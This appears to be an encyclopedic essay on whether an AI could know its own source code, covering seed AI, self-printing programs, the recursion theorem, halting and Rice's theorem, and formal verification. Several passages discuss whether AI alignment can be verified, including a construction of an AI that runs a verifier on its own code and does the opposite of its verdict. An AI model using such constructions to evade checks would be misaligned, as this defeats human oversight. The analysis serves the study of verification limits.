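# Whether an AI could know its own source code completely

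## The claim that an AI could know its own code completely

An artificial intelligence is a program, which the computer running it can store, copy and read like any other file. People can't look up the wiring of their own brains in this way. Because of this difference, some computer scientists and futurists expect that a sufficiently capable AI would understand its own program and could rewrite any part of it with insight into what the change would do. Other writers hold that a system reasoning about itself always leaves something unsettled, citing theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and later logicians proved from 1931 onwards.

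The disagreement is hard to judge because "knowing one's own code" can mean several things, some much harder than others. A programmer can give a program its own text with a few lines of code. Theorems rule out certain other kinds of self-knowledge, but only under conditions that popular accounts tend to omit.

### How the claim arose

Discussion usually starts with the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends little on self-knowledge, because the machine needs skill at design and could use it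 to build a successor quite unlike itself. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain the circuitry's behaviour only partly.

In a 1966 passage, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected rapid evolution once a machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reproduces the passage.

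The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then made self-understanding part of the definition of "seed AI". In a November 1999 mailing list post, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and explained it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. Another subscriber, Rob Harris, had asked what "understand" means for a program. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to a four-step scheme, which the glossary of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sets out. Representing a thing means having data structures that can hold it. Noticing it means telling a representation that makes sense from a random one. Understanding it means seeing what it is for and what causes its features, and inventing means starting from a goal and arriving at a design.

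The same work contains the boldest version of the claim. A seed AI has full access to its own source code, and a mature one can modify any byte of memory it can see. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI's beliefs about its design and the design itself "are, in some sense, interchangeable". He reasoned that a feature missing from the AI's picture of itself will sooner or later disappear in a rewrite, and that the AI can install any feature it believes it should have. This is plausible for the design as written, because an AI with write access can make a line of its program match its belief about that line. But it can't do the same with the line's consequences, which follow from the program whatever the AI believes.

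A year later the claim had stages. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described four epochs in an AI's understanding of code:

1. It can transform code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. Yudkowsky did not count this as understanding in any real sense.
2. It grasps simple design purposes. It can see, for instance, what two differently built versions of the same data structure have in common.
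3. It can connect a measure of usefulness inside its own thinking, such as how fast a concept comes to mind, with the particular algorithm responsible.
4. It can draw a continuous line from an abstract idea of intelligence, through its view of its own thinking, down to source code and stored data.

On this account, a young AI would understand only small parts of itself because it would be bad at understanding any complicated system.

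The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the most explicit list of what a self-improving system would have to know in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He defined self-improving systems as having formal models of their own program, the programming language, the logic they reason in and the hardware they run on. They watch themselves run, reason about possible changes, and "can change every aspect of themselves". Omohundro said that no such system existed, though at least five groups were trying to build one. He also discussed a possible infinite regress, in which the system thinks about what to do, then about how to think about it, and so on. He argued that the regress stops when acting has a higher expected value than further thought. This is a good answer to the worry about paralysis, but it also means that the system acts while some questions about itself are still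 open.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel research artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they wrote that Good's explosion has "one absolute prerequisite", which is that the AGI must be smart enough to understand its own design. They thought a good enough AGI would meet this requirement almost by definition, because an AGI has every kind of intelligence that humans have, and some humans will understand AGI design by the time one exists. The assumption that some humans will understand the design is the weak step. Engineers can train a large neural network without knowing why it answers as it does, and an AGI that merely matched those engineers would not know either.

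*Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum reference entry last updated in 2020, gives the settled form of the claim, that the AI must understand "the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own programming". The entry points to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself after proving the change worthwhile, as a rigorous specification. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code now routinely write AI code, and Scientific American discusses them alongside Good's idea.

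These writers described full access, models at every level and the power to change any part, but none of them wrote that an AI would know every truth about itself. Taken without limit, their descriptions lead to complete self-knowledge, in the sense of knowing every truth of some stated kind about one's own program, and the critics attack that version of the claim.

The economist Friedrich Hayek called the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction" in 1952. Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020) links his remark to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The technologist Nova Spivack draws a similar conclusion about machines in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that retraining doesn't solve the problem, since it only produces a new system with limits of its own. The critics' thesis is that every system has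 truths of a specified kind about itself that it cannot establish.

### What counts as the code

The "code" of an AI can mean several things, including its program text and its weights. The program text is what a programmer writes. In a present-day neural network this text is short, and it mostly fixes the order in which the machine multiplies and adds. The weights are the numbers that the network acquires in training, and they determine most of its behaviour. So although the source code of an ordinary program is just its text, the source code of a neural network has to include the weights as well.

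The running state is the content of memory at one instant, including intermediate results and the conversation so far. Two machines with identical source code can be in quite different running states. Hardware is the physical machine. Omohundro had reason to include it in the list of models, because the source code determines what will happen only if the chips execute each instruction as specified.

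Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, distinguished "consciously modifying cognitive content" from "consciously modifying source code". He was writing in an exchange with Goertzel, who had contrasted a brain that learns with a brain that could rebuild its own neurons. The distinction is less clear in trained networks, because what a network has learned is stored in its weights, which are part of its source code. A network can therefore have a complete copy of the file that contains its knowledge and still be unable to find any particular piece of knowledge there.

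### Seven senses of knowing one's code

At least seven abilities go by the name of knowing one's own code, and a system can have some of them without the others.

1. A program may have its own text, in the sense that it holds a complete copy and can use it as data. Nothing about understanding follows from this.
2. It may know its behaviour, meaning what the text will do on every input. Omohundro gave a good example of the distance between text and behaviour. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined a piece of code of about 30 lines over some six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events would make it fail.
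3. It may predict its own choices. This looks like a special case of knowing its behaviour, but the prediction is now one of the things going on inside the program, and the program can react to it.
4. It may know its present running state. Here the difficulty is partly one of room, since a record of the memory has to go somewhere in the memory.
5. It may know that its own reasoning is sound, so that whatever it proves is true. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* describes the trouble: certifying a theorem prover takes a stronger system, which then lacks a certificate itself.
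6. It may know which program it is. Yudkowsky recalled a remark by Douglas Lenat, the creator of the knowledge base Cyc, that Cyc knew there was a computer called Cyc but "does not know that it is Cyc". Self-rewriting adds a complication, which Yampolskiy raised: once a system has replaced most of its code, it is unclear what "self" refers to.
7. A neural network may understand its weights, that is, know what the numbers do and why they produce the answers they produce.

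An AI could contain its full source code from its first day, as in item 1, and still make no progress on item 7 for years. The theorems critics cite mostly concern items 2, 3 and 5.

### Formal theories

Several of those theorems concern proof in an exact sense. A formal theory consists of axioms, which are statements accepted at the start, and rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. The axioms and rules are precise enough for a computer to check any proof.

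A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if a program prints 8, a theory whose only axiom about the program is that it prints 7 may be consistent, but it is wrong about the program. An AI could likewise have a consistent but false account of its own code.

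Because proofs can be checked mechanically, a computer can generate every possible string of symbols in order of length, test each one, and keep those that are proofs. Given unlimited time, it will reach every theorem of the theory. This counts against the claim in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that an AI could not have originated the theorem about its own limits, though it could verify and apply the theorem once somebody supplied it. If the AI can check the proof, it can also find it by blind search. The search would take absurdly long, so verifying and originating may well differ in practice, but they do not differ in principle.

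### The diagonal argument

Most of the impossibility results are based on one short construction. Suppose three programs each answer yes or no to each of three inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | **no** |

The answers on the diagonal, where the program's number equals the input's number, are yes, yes, no. Reversing each one gives no, no, yes. A program D that gives these reversed answers differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2 and from program 3 on input 3. D therefore matches no row of the table, and the same method works for any table of answers. A diagonal argument is any proof that builds an item that differs from the nth entry of a list at the nth place.

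The three-row example becomes a theorem when the list is endless. Suppose a computer could print, one after another, every program that answers yes or no on all inputs, and no other programs. A program D could then take a number n, find the nth program on the list, run it on n, and give the opposite answer. D always answers, so it must be on the list, say in place 57. But on input 57, D must give the opposite of program 57's answer. Since program 57 is D itself, this is a contradiction, so no computer can print such a list.

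Self-reference enters at the diagonal cell, where a program receives its own number, which serves as a name for its own text.

The contradiction depends on the assumption that every program on the list always answers. Without that assumption, a computer can easily list all programs, including D and others that can run forever. If D is program 57, then on input 57 it starts running itself on the same input, which starts another run, and so on. It never answers, so that cell of the table is blank and there is no contradiction. Other diagonal arguments also show that certain assumptions cannot all be true together, and much of what they imply about a real AI depends on which of those assumptions it would have to satisfy.

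### Impossible in general and impossible for one system

For item 2, critics of the futurist claim most often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its text is written. As stated in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the text. For example, a computer can readily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

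By Rice's theorem, every algorithm for checking arbitrary programs fails on some program, but that program can differ from one algorithm to another. No single program makes every algorithm fail, because for any yes-or-no question about a given program, either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Knowing which one is right requires grounds, such as a proof. The limits for a single system are therefore limits on proof, and they are relative to a particular formal theory. A stronger theory may settle a question about a program that a weaker one leaves open.

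Even a very general program can have properties that are easy to prove. For example, a program that can run any other program might have a filter that deletes a certain word from its output. Nobody can predict everything this program will do, but anyone who reads the filter can prove that the word will never appear. The program could prove this too, if it had its own source code and a modest ability to reason about it.

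Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a fixed, finite system can in principle be verified at a given moment, though in the worst case the computation would take too long to be practical. The paper goes further in its summary principle, which is that no system general enough to count as an AGI can be certified by an algorithm. Rice's theorem does not support that principle, because it is a result about the class of all programs and does not imply that each program in the class is unverifiable.

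The title of Nova Spivack's paper also goes further than its theorem. The title denies that any AI can fully verify itself. The theorem, which a computer has checked, rules out an internal procedure that returns a correct verdict on every input, for any behavioural property that is sometimes present and sometimes absent. To know one thing about its own program, an AI would need only a proof about that program. If it had also written the program, it could have done so in a way that made the proof easy to find.

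## Holding a full copy of one's own code

A program knows its own code in the least demanding sense if it holds the complete text and can use it as data. An old objection is that even this is impossible, because a complete description of a system must cover everything in the system, including the description. The description would then have to contain a smaller description of itself, which would have to contain a smaller one still, and so on without end.

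The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899) gave the best-known illustration of this regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it a map of England that shows every marking on the country's surface. The map is one of those markings, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain another, and so on. If any of these maps had no map inside it, the drawing would be incomplete. Royce accepted that nobody could make such a map and that it would require infinitely divisible ground.

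Royce, however, did not regard the endlessness as a fault. Peters (2008) explains in *Resemblance Made Absolutely Exact* that Royce devised the map for a dispute with the philosopher F. H. Bradley, whose arguments kept ending in infinite regresses. Royce replied with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, under which a collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers in this way, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. No finite collection can be paired with only part of itself, and the regress objection is sound on this point. A program has finitely many characters, so a character-for-character copy of its whole text can't be only part of that text.

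A program only has to be able to produce a copy of its source code, not contain one. It can then hold that copy in working memory, separate from the source text. Royce noted that a finite system can correspond exactly to the whole of itself, as a crystal does when a rotation brings it back to the same shape. Similarly, when a program reads its own file, the text serves as its own map, so the program doesn't need a smaller one.

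### A program that prints itself

Even a program that can't open its own file can produce its text. The obvious method is to add a line that stores the full text in a variable. Gladychev (2019), in *Computer Viruses*, shows that this attempt does run into the regress, because the stored text has to include the line that stores it. His remedy is to leave that line out of the stored text and have the program reconstruct it. The following Python program does so in three lines:

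```
data = 'print("data =", repr(data))\nprint(data)'
print("data =", repr(data))
print(data)
```

Line 1 stores a string of characters under the name `data`. The string is a copy of lines 2 and 3, with `\n` marking the line break between them. It contains no description of line 1.

Line 2 prints `data =` and then the string in quoted form. Python's `repr` restores the quotation marks and turns the line break back into `\n`, so the output is an exact copy of line 1.

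Line 3 prints the string as plain text, without quotation marks and with a real line break. This output is an exact copy of lines 2 and 3, which completes the program.

The program uses lines 2 and 3 as instructions and the string as data. The string describes only the instructions. It does not need a description of its own, because the instructions can recover line 1 by putting the string in quotation marks. The program avoids the regress by using one description twice instead of needing a new one at every level.

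With a small change, the program can store its output in a variable instead of printing it. It then holds its own full text and can count the characters or search for a word. This makes the program longer, since the programmer has to write every new instruction twice, once as an instruction and once inside the string.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same division of labour to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. He faced a version of the regress objection. A machine that builds another needs a complete plan of it and the equipment to follow the plan, so it seems that the builder must always be more complicated than what it builds. In a later version of the design, where machines consist of cells on a grid, von Neumann calculated that the plan of a machine filling a rectangle of n cells takes up at least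 2n + 12 cells, so the plan cannot fit inside the machine.

His solution has four parts:

- A constructor reads a plan and builds whatever the plan describes.
- A copier duplicates a plan without interpreting it.
- A controller switches the other two on in the right order.
- A tape carries the plan of the constructor, copier and controller. It contains no plan of the tape.

The controller first has the copier turn the plan into two identical plans. The constructor then uses up one of them to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining plan to the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything the old one had at the start, so it can repeat the process.

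Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that the machine needs both a constructor and a copier because the description cannot describe itself, so the machine must copy it as well as interpret it. In the Python program, line 2 acts as the copier by reproducing the string as a string, and line 3 acts as the constructor by turning the string into instructions. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) draw a similar parallel with their own Python program in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

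Von Neumann also considered whether the machine could inspect its own body instead of reading a tape. He thought this would probably fail, because probing an active part may activate it and so change the machine during the inspection. The tape does not change while the machine reads it. A program's stored text has the same advantage over its running state, which changes as the program examines it.

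Von Neumann did not finish every detail of the design. According to *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995), James Thatcher later completed the missing parts of the constructor and simplified others.

### The recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already published a more general result in 1938. It covers every task that a program could perform with its own text, and printing is only the simplest of them. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the recursion theorem in this form: for every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program p\* that takes one input, such that for every input d,

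p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

The left side of the equation runs p\* on d alone, while the right side runs p on the text of p\* and d. The equation means that either both runs give the same result or neither finishes. A programmer can therefore write p as though somebody were going to supply the program's own text as the first input, and the theorem converts p into p\*, which supplies that text itself.

The proof needs a tool called a specialiser. Given a two-input program q and a value v, the specialiser s produces the text of a one-input program, s(q, v), which behaves like q with its first input fixed at v. The specialiser is easy to write because it only has to delete the first input from the line where q reads its inputs and add a line that sets that variable to v.

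1. Write a program r that takes two inputs, q and d. It computes the text s(q, q), and then runs p on that text and d.
2. Let p\* be the program s(r, r).
3. By the definition of s, running p\* on d gives the same result as running r on r and d.
4. By the definition of r, this is the result of running p on s(r, r) and d.
5. But s(r, r) is p\*, so the result is p(p\*, d), as the theorem requires.

In s(r, r), the program r occurs once as instructions and once as data, as in the Python example. The step from q to s(q, q) is the diagonal step again, but Kleene did not reverse the answer, so he obtained a working program instead of a contradiction.

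The theorem assumes only that the programming language can express every computable function and has a specialiser. Jones describes one application, a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. He also shows that, with suitable data structures, a program can assemble its own text in a fixed number of steps, without any loops or tests. In a more primitive language, where all data are strings of two symbols, he measured between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to assemble the text for a small program p.

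*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (Durand, Romashchenko and Shen, 2018) gives an even shorter proof of a closely related version. The proof assumes a language with a command GetText, which returns the text of the running program, and a command Execute, which runs any text as a program. These commands are easy to add, because the software that runs a program already has the program's text. For any computable rule π that turns programs into other programs, the program Execute(π(GetText())) applies π to its own text and runs the result, so it behaves exactly as its rewritten version does. So no such rule changes the behaviour of every program, even one meant to improve them all.

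### Running a simulation of oneself

Once a program has its own text, it can run that text with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In the simplest case, p only interprets its first input. The program p\* then fetches its own text and starts to simulate itself. The simulated copy does the same, and the process never ends. Jones points out that the recursion theorem gives no information about the answer in this case, because the equation reduces to p\*(d) = p\*(d).

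Each further simulated copy takes much longer to start. Suppose simulating one step takes 10 steps, and each copy needs 1,000 of its own steps to fetch the text. The first simulated copy starts after 1,000 steps of the real machine, the second after 11,000 and the third after 111,000. The tenth starts after about 1.1 trillion steps, which takes about 19 minutes at a billion steps per second. At that speed, the twentieth would start after roughly 350,000 years.

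Memory runs out more slowly. Each copy's memory is inside the memory of the copy that simulates it. All the copies could share one stored text of the code, but each still needs its own record of how far it has got, so any finite machine would eventually run out of room.

A nested simulation can finish if each copy has a smaller task than the one above it. Jones's example is a program that computes the factorial of n, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It multiplies n by the result of simulating itself on n − 1, and returns 1 when the input is 0. For n = 3, it starts three nested copies and returns 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. The method is correct but takes exponential time, because the innermost copy runs through every interpreter above it. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues avoided this by having one interpreter handle all the nested calls directly, which made the running time proportional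 to n. A time limit can also stop the regress. For example, the "introspection program" of Zhang and colleagues simulates itself for at most T steps.

Self-simulation can also continue without end, given infinite space. Durand, Romashchenko and Shen construct a set of square tiles with coloured edges, where neighbouring tiles must have the same colour on the edge they share. The tiles can cover the infinite plane, but only in patterns that split into blocks of N by N tiles, and the blocks fit together by the same rules as single tiles. The middle of each block holds the record of a computation, with the computer's memory laid out from left to right and time running upwards. This computation checks that the block's edges obey the rules and that the block carries the right program. It can check the program because the program has access to its own text.

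Because the blocks behave like tiles, they form larger blocks N² tiles wide, which form blocks N³ tiles wide, and so on. Each level needs N times as much width for memory and N times as much height for time as the level below. The pattern needs an infinite plane, whereas Royce's map needed infinitely divisible ground.

### Whether the text matches the running code

The recursion theorem guarantees that p\* works with the correct text. A designer can prove this, but the program may have no way to check it. Suppose someone adds a fourth line, `print("hello")`, to the Python program and leaves the string alone. The program now prints its old three lines followed by "hello". Its copy of itself is out of date, and the program can't discover this by studying the copy, because the copy hasn't changed. A program that reads its own file has a similar problem if someone edits the file after the program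 has started.

The program can more safely read the memory from which the processor takes its instructions. The text it reads then matches the running code as long as the hardware works as intended. But that memory holds machine code, which a compiler has usually translated from the language the programmers wrote in. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Ken Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler can add code that doesn't appear in a program's source text. One way to check for such additions is to compile the suspect compiler's source with two independent compilers, then use each resulting compiler to compile that source again. The two final outputs should be identical.

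Such checks give good evidence about a physical machine, but not proof. An engineer examining the machine from outside would need the same evidence, so the remaining doubt has little to do with self-reference.

A program can hold a full copy of its own source code, with every character in its place, so complete self-knowledge in this first sense is attainable. This is also true of a neural network, although its weights make the copy far larger.

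## Knowing what the code will do

A program that holds its full text can run that text on any input. If the run ends, the program has learned what it does on that one input. If the run is still going after an hour, it may finish in another minute or never. No number of test runs covers every possible input, so to know all of its behaviour, the program would need a way to work out from the text what it does on inputs it hasn't tried.

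### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if its run eventually finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the one halts on the other. The recursion theorem makes the proof short. Suppose that H is such a checker. It always finishes, and it always answers either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer can then write a program C that works as follows:

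1. C obtains its own text.
2. It runs H on that text and on the input C has received.
3. If H answers "halts", C goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", C stops.

Either answer is wrong, so H can't exist.

The proof assumes that H always finishes, never makes a mistake, and handles every program, including one written to defeat it. It doesn't cover a checker that may also answer "don't know", and programmers use many such checkers. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, because C needs room to run H.

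### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting.

No checker can decide for every program whether it returns 7 on input 0, because such a checker could also decide whether any program A halts on any input d. To do so, it would check a new program N that first runs A on d and then, if that run finishes, returns 7. If A halts on d, N returns 7 on every input, including 0. If A runs forever, N never returns anything. Checking N would therefore show whether A halts on d, and no program can decide halting for every program. For other properties, N's last step runs a program that has the property, or one that lacks it if programs that never answer already have it.

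In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct construction. They imagine a verifier that can tell whether any given AI's outputs are all acceptable. They then build a version of program C, an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict on at least one input.

### All programs and one program

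In these constructions, the program on which the checker fails contains the checker itself. The two theorems therefore rule out a single method that works for all programs, but not knowing what a particular program will do.

Some recent papers overlook this distinction. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI as performing well on a stated range of tasks, which makes it a behavioural property. He concludes that no computable procedure can certify it soundly and completely, even one that the agent itself runs, and that self-improvement schemes that rely on such a certificate are "ill-posed". But an agent that wants to certify itself needs a correct verdict only about itself, not about every agent.

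*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. This is partly true. One example is a program U that runs whatever program it receives as input. U is a single program with a fixed text, but no algorithm can tell for every input whether U halts on it, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem for all programs.

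An AI that runs any program its users supply, without limits on time or memory, is in the same position as U. It can know for many inputs whether it will finish, and it may be able to prove general facts about all its inputs. But it cannot know exactly which inputs it will finish on, so its self-knowledge is incomplete in this respect. A time limit on each request removes the problem, because the AI then knows that it always finishes.

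### A program that defeats one theory

A related argument applies to a single reasoner and names a single truth that it can't establish. Let T be a formal theory that can verify any finite computation step by step, as Peano arithmetic can. The program P does the following:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof in T of the statement "P never halts".
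3. If it finds such a proof, it halts.

If T is consistent, then P never halts, and T cannot prove that it never halts. The argument has two parts.

Suppose that P halts. It must then have found a proof in T that P never halts. But a halting run is a finite computation, so T can also prove that P halts. These two proofs contradict each other, which is impossible in a consistent theory, so P never halts.

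Now suppose T proves that P never halts. The search would reach that proof after finitely many steps, and P would halt. But P never halts, so T has no such proof.

If T is sound, it can't prove that P halts either, because that statement is false. Every sound theory of this kind therefore can't settle whether its own version of P halts. Anyone who accepts that T is consistent can conclude that P never halts. A reasoner confined to T can prove only that if T is consistent, P never halts, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T can't prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of T as an axiom produces a stronger theory that can prove P never halts, but there is another program whose behaviour the stronger theory can't settle.

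An AI that reasons in T and runs programs on request would never finish running P, but it can't prove this fact about its own behaviour. This gap does little harm. The AI can run P for a million steps and then prove what happened in those steps, and it can do the same for any question about a fixed number of steps. P was also built specifically so that T couldn't prove it runs forever. The theorem doesn't establish whether T can settle an ordinary question about the AI's code, such as whether it ever deletes a certain file.

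### Whether the code is as short as possible

An AI that wanted to improve itself might look for a shorter program that does the same work. A limit on this search goes back to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work in the 1970s. For every sound theory, there is a program length beyond which the theory cannot prove that any program is the shortest for its task.

The proof uses a program B, which knows its own length because it has its own text:

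1. B searches the proofs of T for one which shows that some program longer than B is the shortest for its task.
2. If it finds such a proof, about a program Q, it runs Q on the input that B received and returns Q's answer.

If the search succeeded, B would behave exactly as Q does, because it would find the same Q each time. But B is shorter than Q, so Q would not be the shortest program for its task, and T would have proved a false statement, which a sound theory never does. So the search never succeeds, and T can't prove that any program longer than B is the shortest for its task.

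Most of B is a proof checker for T. Suppose the checker and the search together take up 20,000 characters. Then no proof in T can show that a program longer than that is the shortest one for its task. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that proof checkers are small programs. The weights of a large neural network, by contrast, take up many gigabytes, so an AI of that size that reasons in T can't prove that its code has no shorter equivalent.

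An AI may find a shorter program than its own, prove that the two behave alike, and switch to it. It can repeat this each time it finds another, but it can't prove that no shorter one exists. This limit matters little in practice, since the shortest program for a task may be extremely slow.

### Machines with finite memory

The theorems about halting assume unlimited memory, and no real computer has that. On a real machine, P would eventually run out of room.

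Finite memory makes a machine's behaviour decidable. For example, a machine with only eight bits of memory is always in one of 256 states, which can be numbered 0 to 255. One such machine adds 6 to its number at each step, subtracts 256 if the result is above 255, and halts if it reaches 0. Each state leads to exactly one next state, so within 256 steps the machine must either halt or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. This machine halts after 85 steps if it starts at 2. If it starts at 1, it returns to 1 after 128 steps without reaching 0, so it never halts.

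The machine can't run this check on itself because it doesn't have enough memory. A checker that marks each visited state needs one bit per state, or 256 bits in total, which is 32 times the machine's memory. A checker that only counts steps and stops at 256 needs eight bits for the machine's number and about eight more for the count, which is still about twice the machine's memory.

Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes "a much larger computer", and that checking the larger computer takes an even larger one. With the counting method, the second computer needs only about twice the memory of the first. Time is the bigger problem, because each added bit doubles the number of states. For a computer with one gigabyte of memory, that number is about 2.4 billion digits long, and a run could pass through a large share of those states before repeating one.

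If a program uses only part of a computer's memory, a checker can fit in the rest and examine the program, but it cannot examine the program and itself together.

### The dispute over machines that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no single method can verify every AI system. They propose building AI systems that are certain to halt, because all of such a system's behaviour can in principle be checked. A neural network is a good starting point because each pass from input to output takes a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and so always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs.

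The guarantee no longer holds when someone puts the network in a loop, as developers do to make an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues propose restoring it with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They grant that finite memory already makes every real computer decidable, but they want a practical bound, around 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. But even at a billion cases a second, one machine would take about 38 million years to check 2^80. Melo and colleagues also grant that a system whose alignment is decidable may be misaligned.

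Gumbau Mezquita replied in June 2026. He concedes that one fixed finite system can be checked in principle, but compares the task to solving chess, a finite and therefore solvable game with about 10^44 positions. His main objection is that a self-improving AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. He relies on a theorem that the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures.

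This objection works only if there is no limit to the hardware the AI can acquire. On a computer with fixed memory, the program text is part of the memory, so a program that rewrites itself moves the computer from one of its possible states to another. An exhaustive check of those states therefore covers every rewrite. The check would take impossibly long whether or not the AI rewrites itself.

Gumbau Mezquita also has a theorem about whether a property survives self-modification. He treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into another, and assumes three things about it:

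- What the new program does depends only on what the old one did, and not on how its text was written.
- At least one program has the property before the rewrite and lacks it afterwards.
- A program that never answers lacks the property both before and after.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite changes its status, from having the property to lacking it or the reverse. Keeping the same status after the rewrite is itself a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

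He concludes that even when a program is known to have the property, no algorithm can tell whether it will still have it after the rewrite. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. The property is answering on every input, and the rewritten program answers on no input except possibly 0. Every program that has the property loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is always right. In this example, no algorithm can tell whether the program had the property to begin with.

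The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the property is answering on input 0, and the rewritten program does on each input what the old one did on the next number up. The new program then answers on 0 exactly when the old one answered on 1. Knowing that the old program answers on 0 doesn't help determine whether it answers on 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. However, an AI chooses which rewrites to make, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may no longer apply if the AI is restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes.

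### Code written to be provable

A much quicker analysis also shows that the eight-bit machine never reaches 0 when it starts at 1. The number 1 is odd, an odd number stays odd when the machine adds 6 or subtracts 256, and 0 is even. This proof requires no simulation and would be just as short if the machine had a billion bits. People often prove things about real programs the same way, by finding a property that is true at the start and showing that every step preserves it. Such a proof covers all possible runs at once.

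A programmer can write code with such a proof in mind. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined so that those properties still hold. One of their designs adds a filter that tests each output against a formal definition of acceptable behaviour and replaces any output that fails with a harmless one. As with the word-deleting filter described earlier, the proof is easy, but they acknowledge that writing the definition is hard.

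For decades such proofs took too much work for most software. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of compiler code.

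Language models have sharply reduced the effort of formal verification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in work with the formal verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A proof checker checked them, so people did not have to. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

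EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass their input to a library. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

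OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while trying to prove programs safe, Claude also found several hundred bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

### What the proofs leave out

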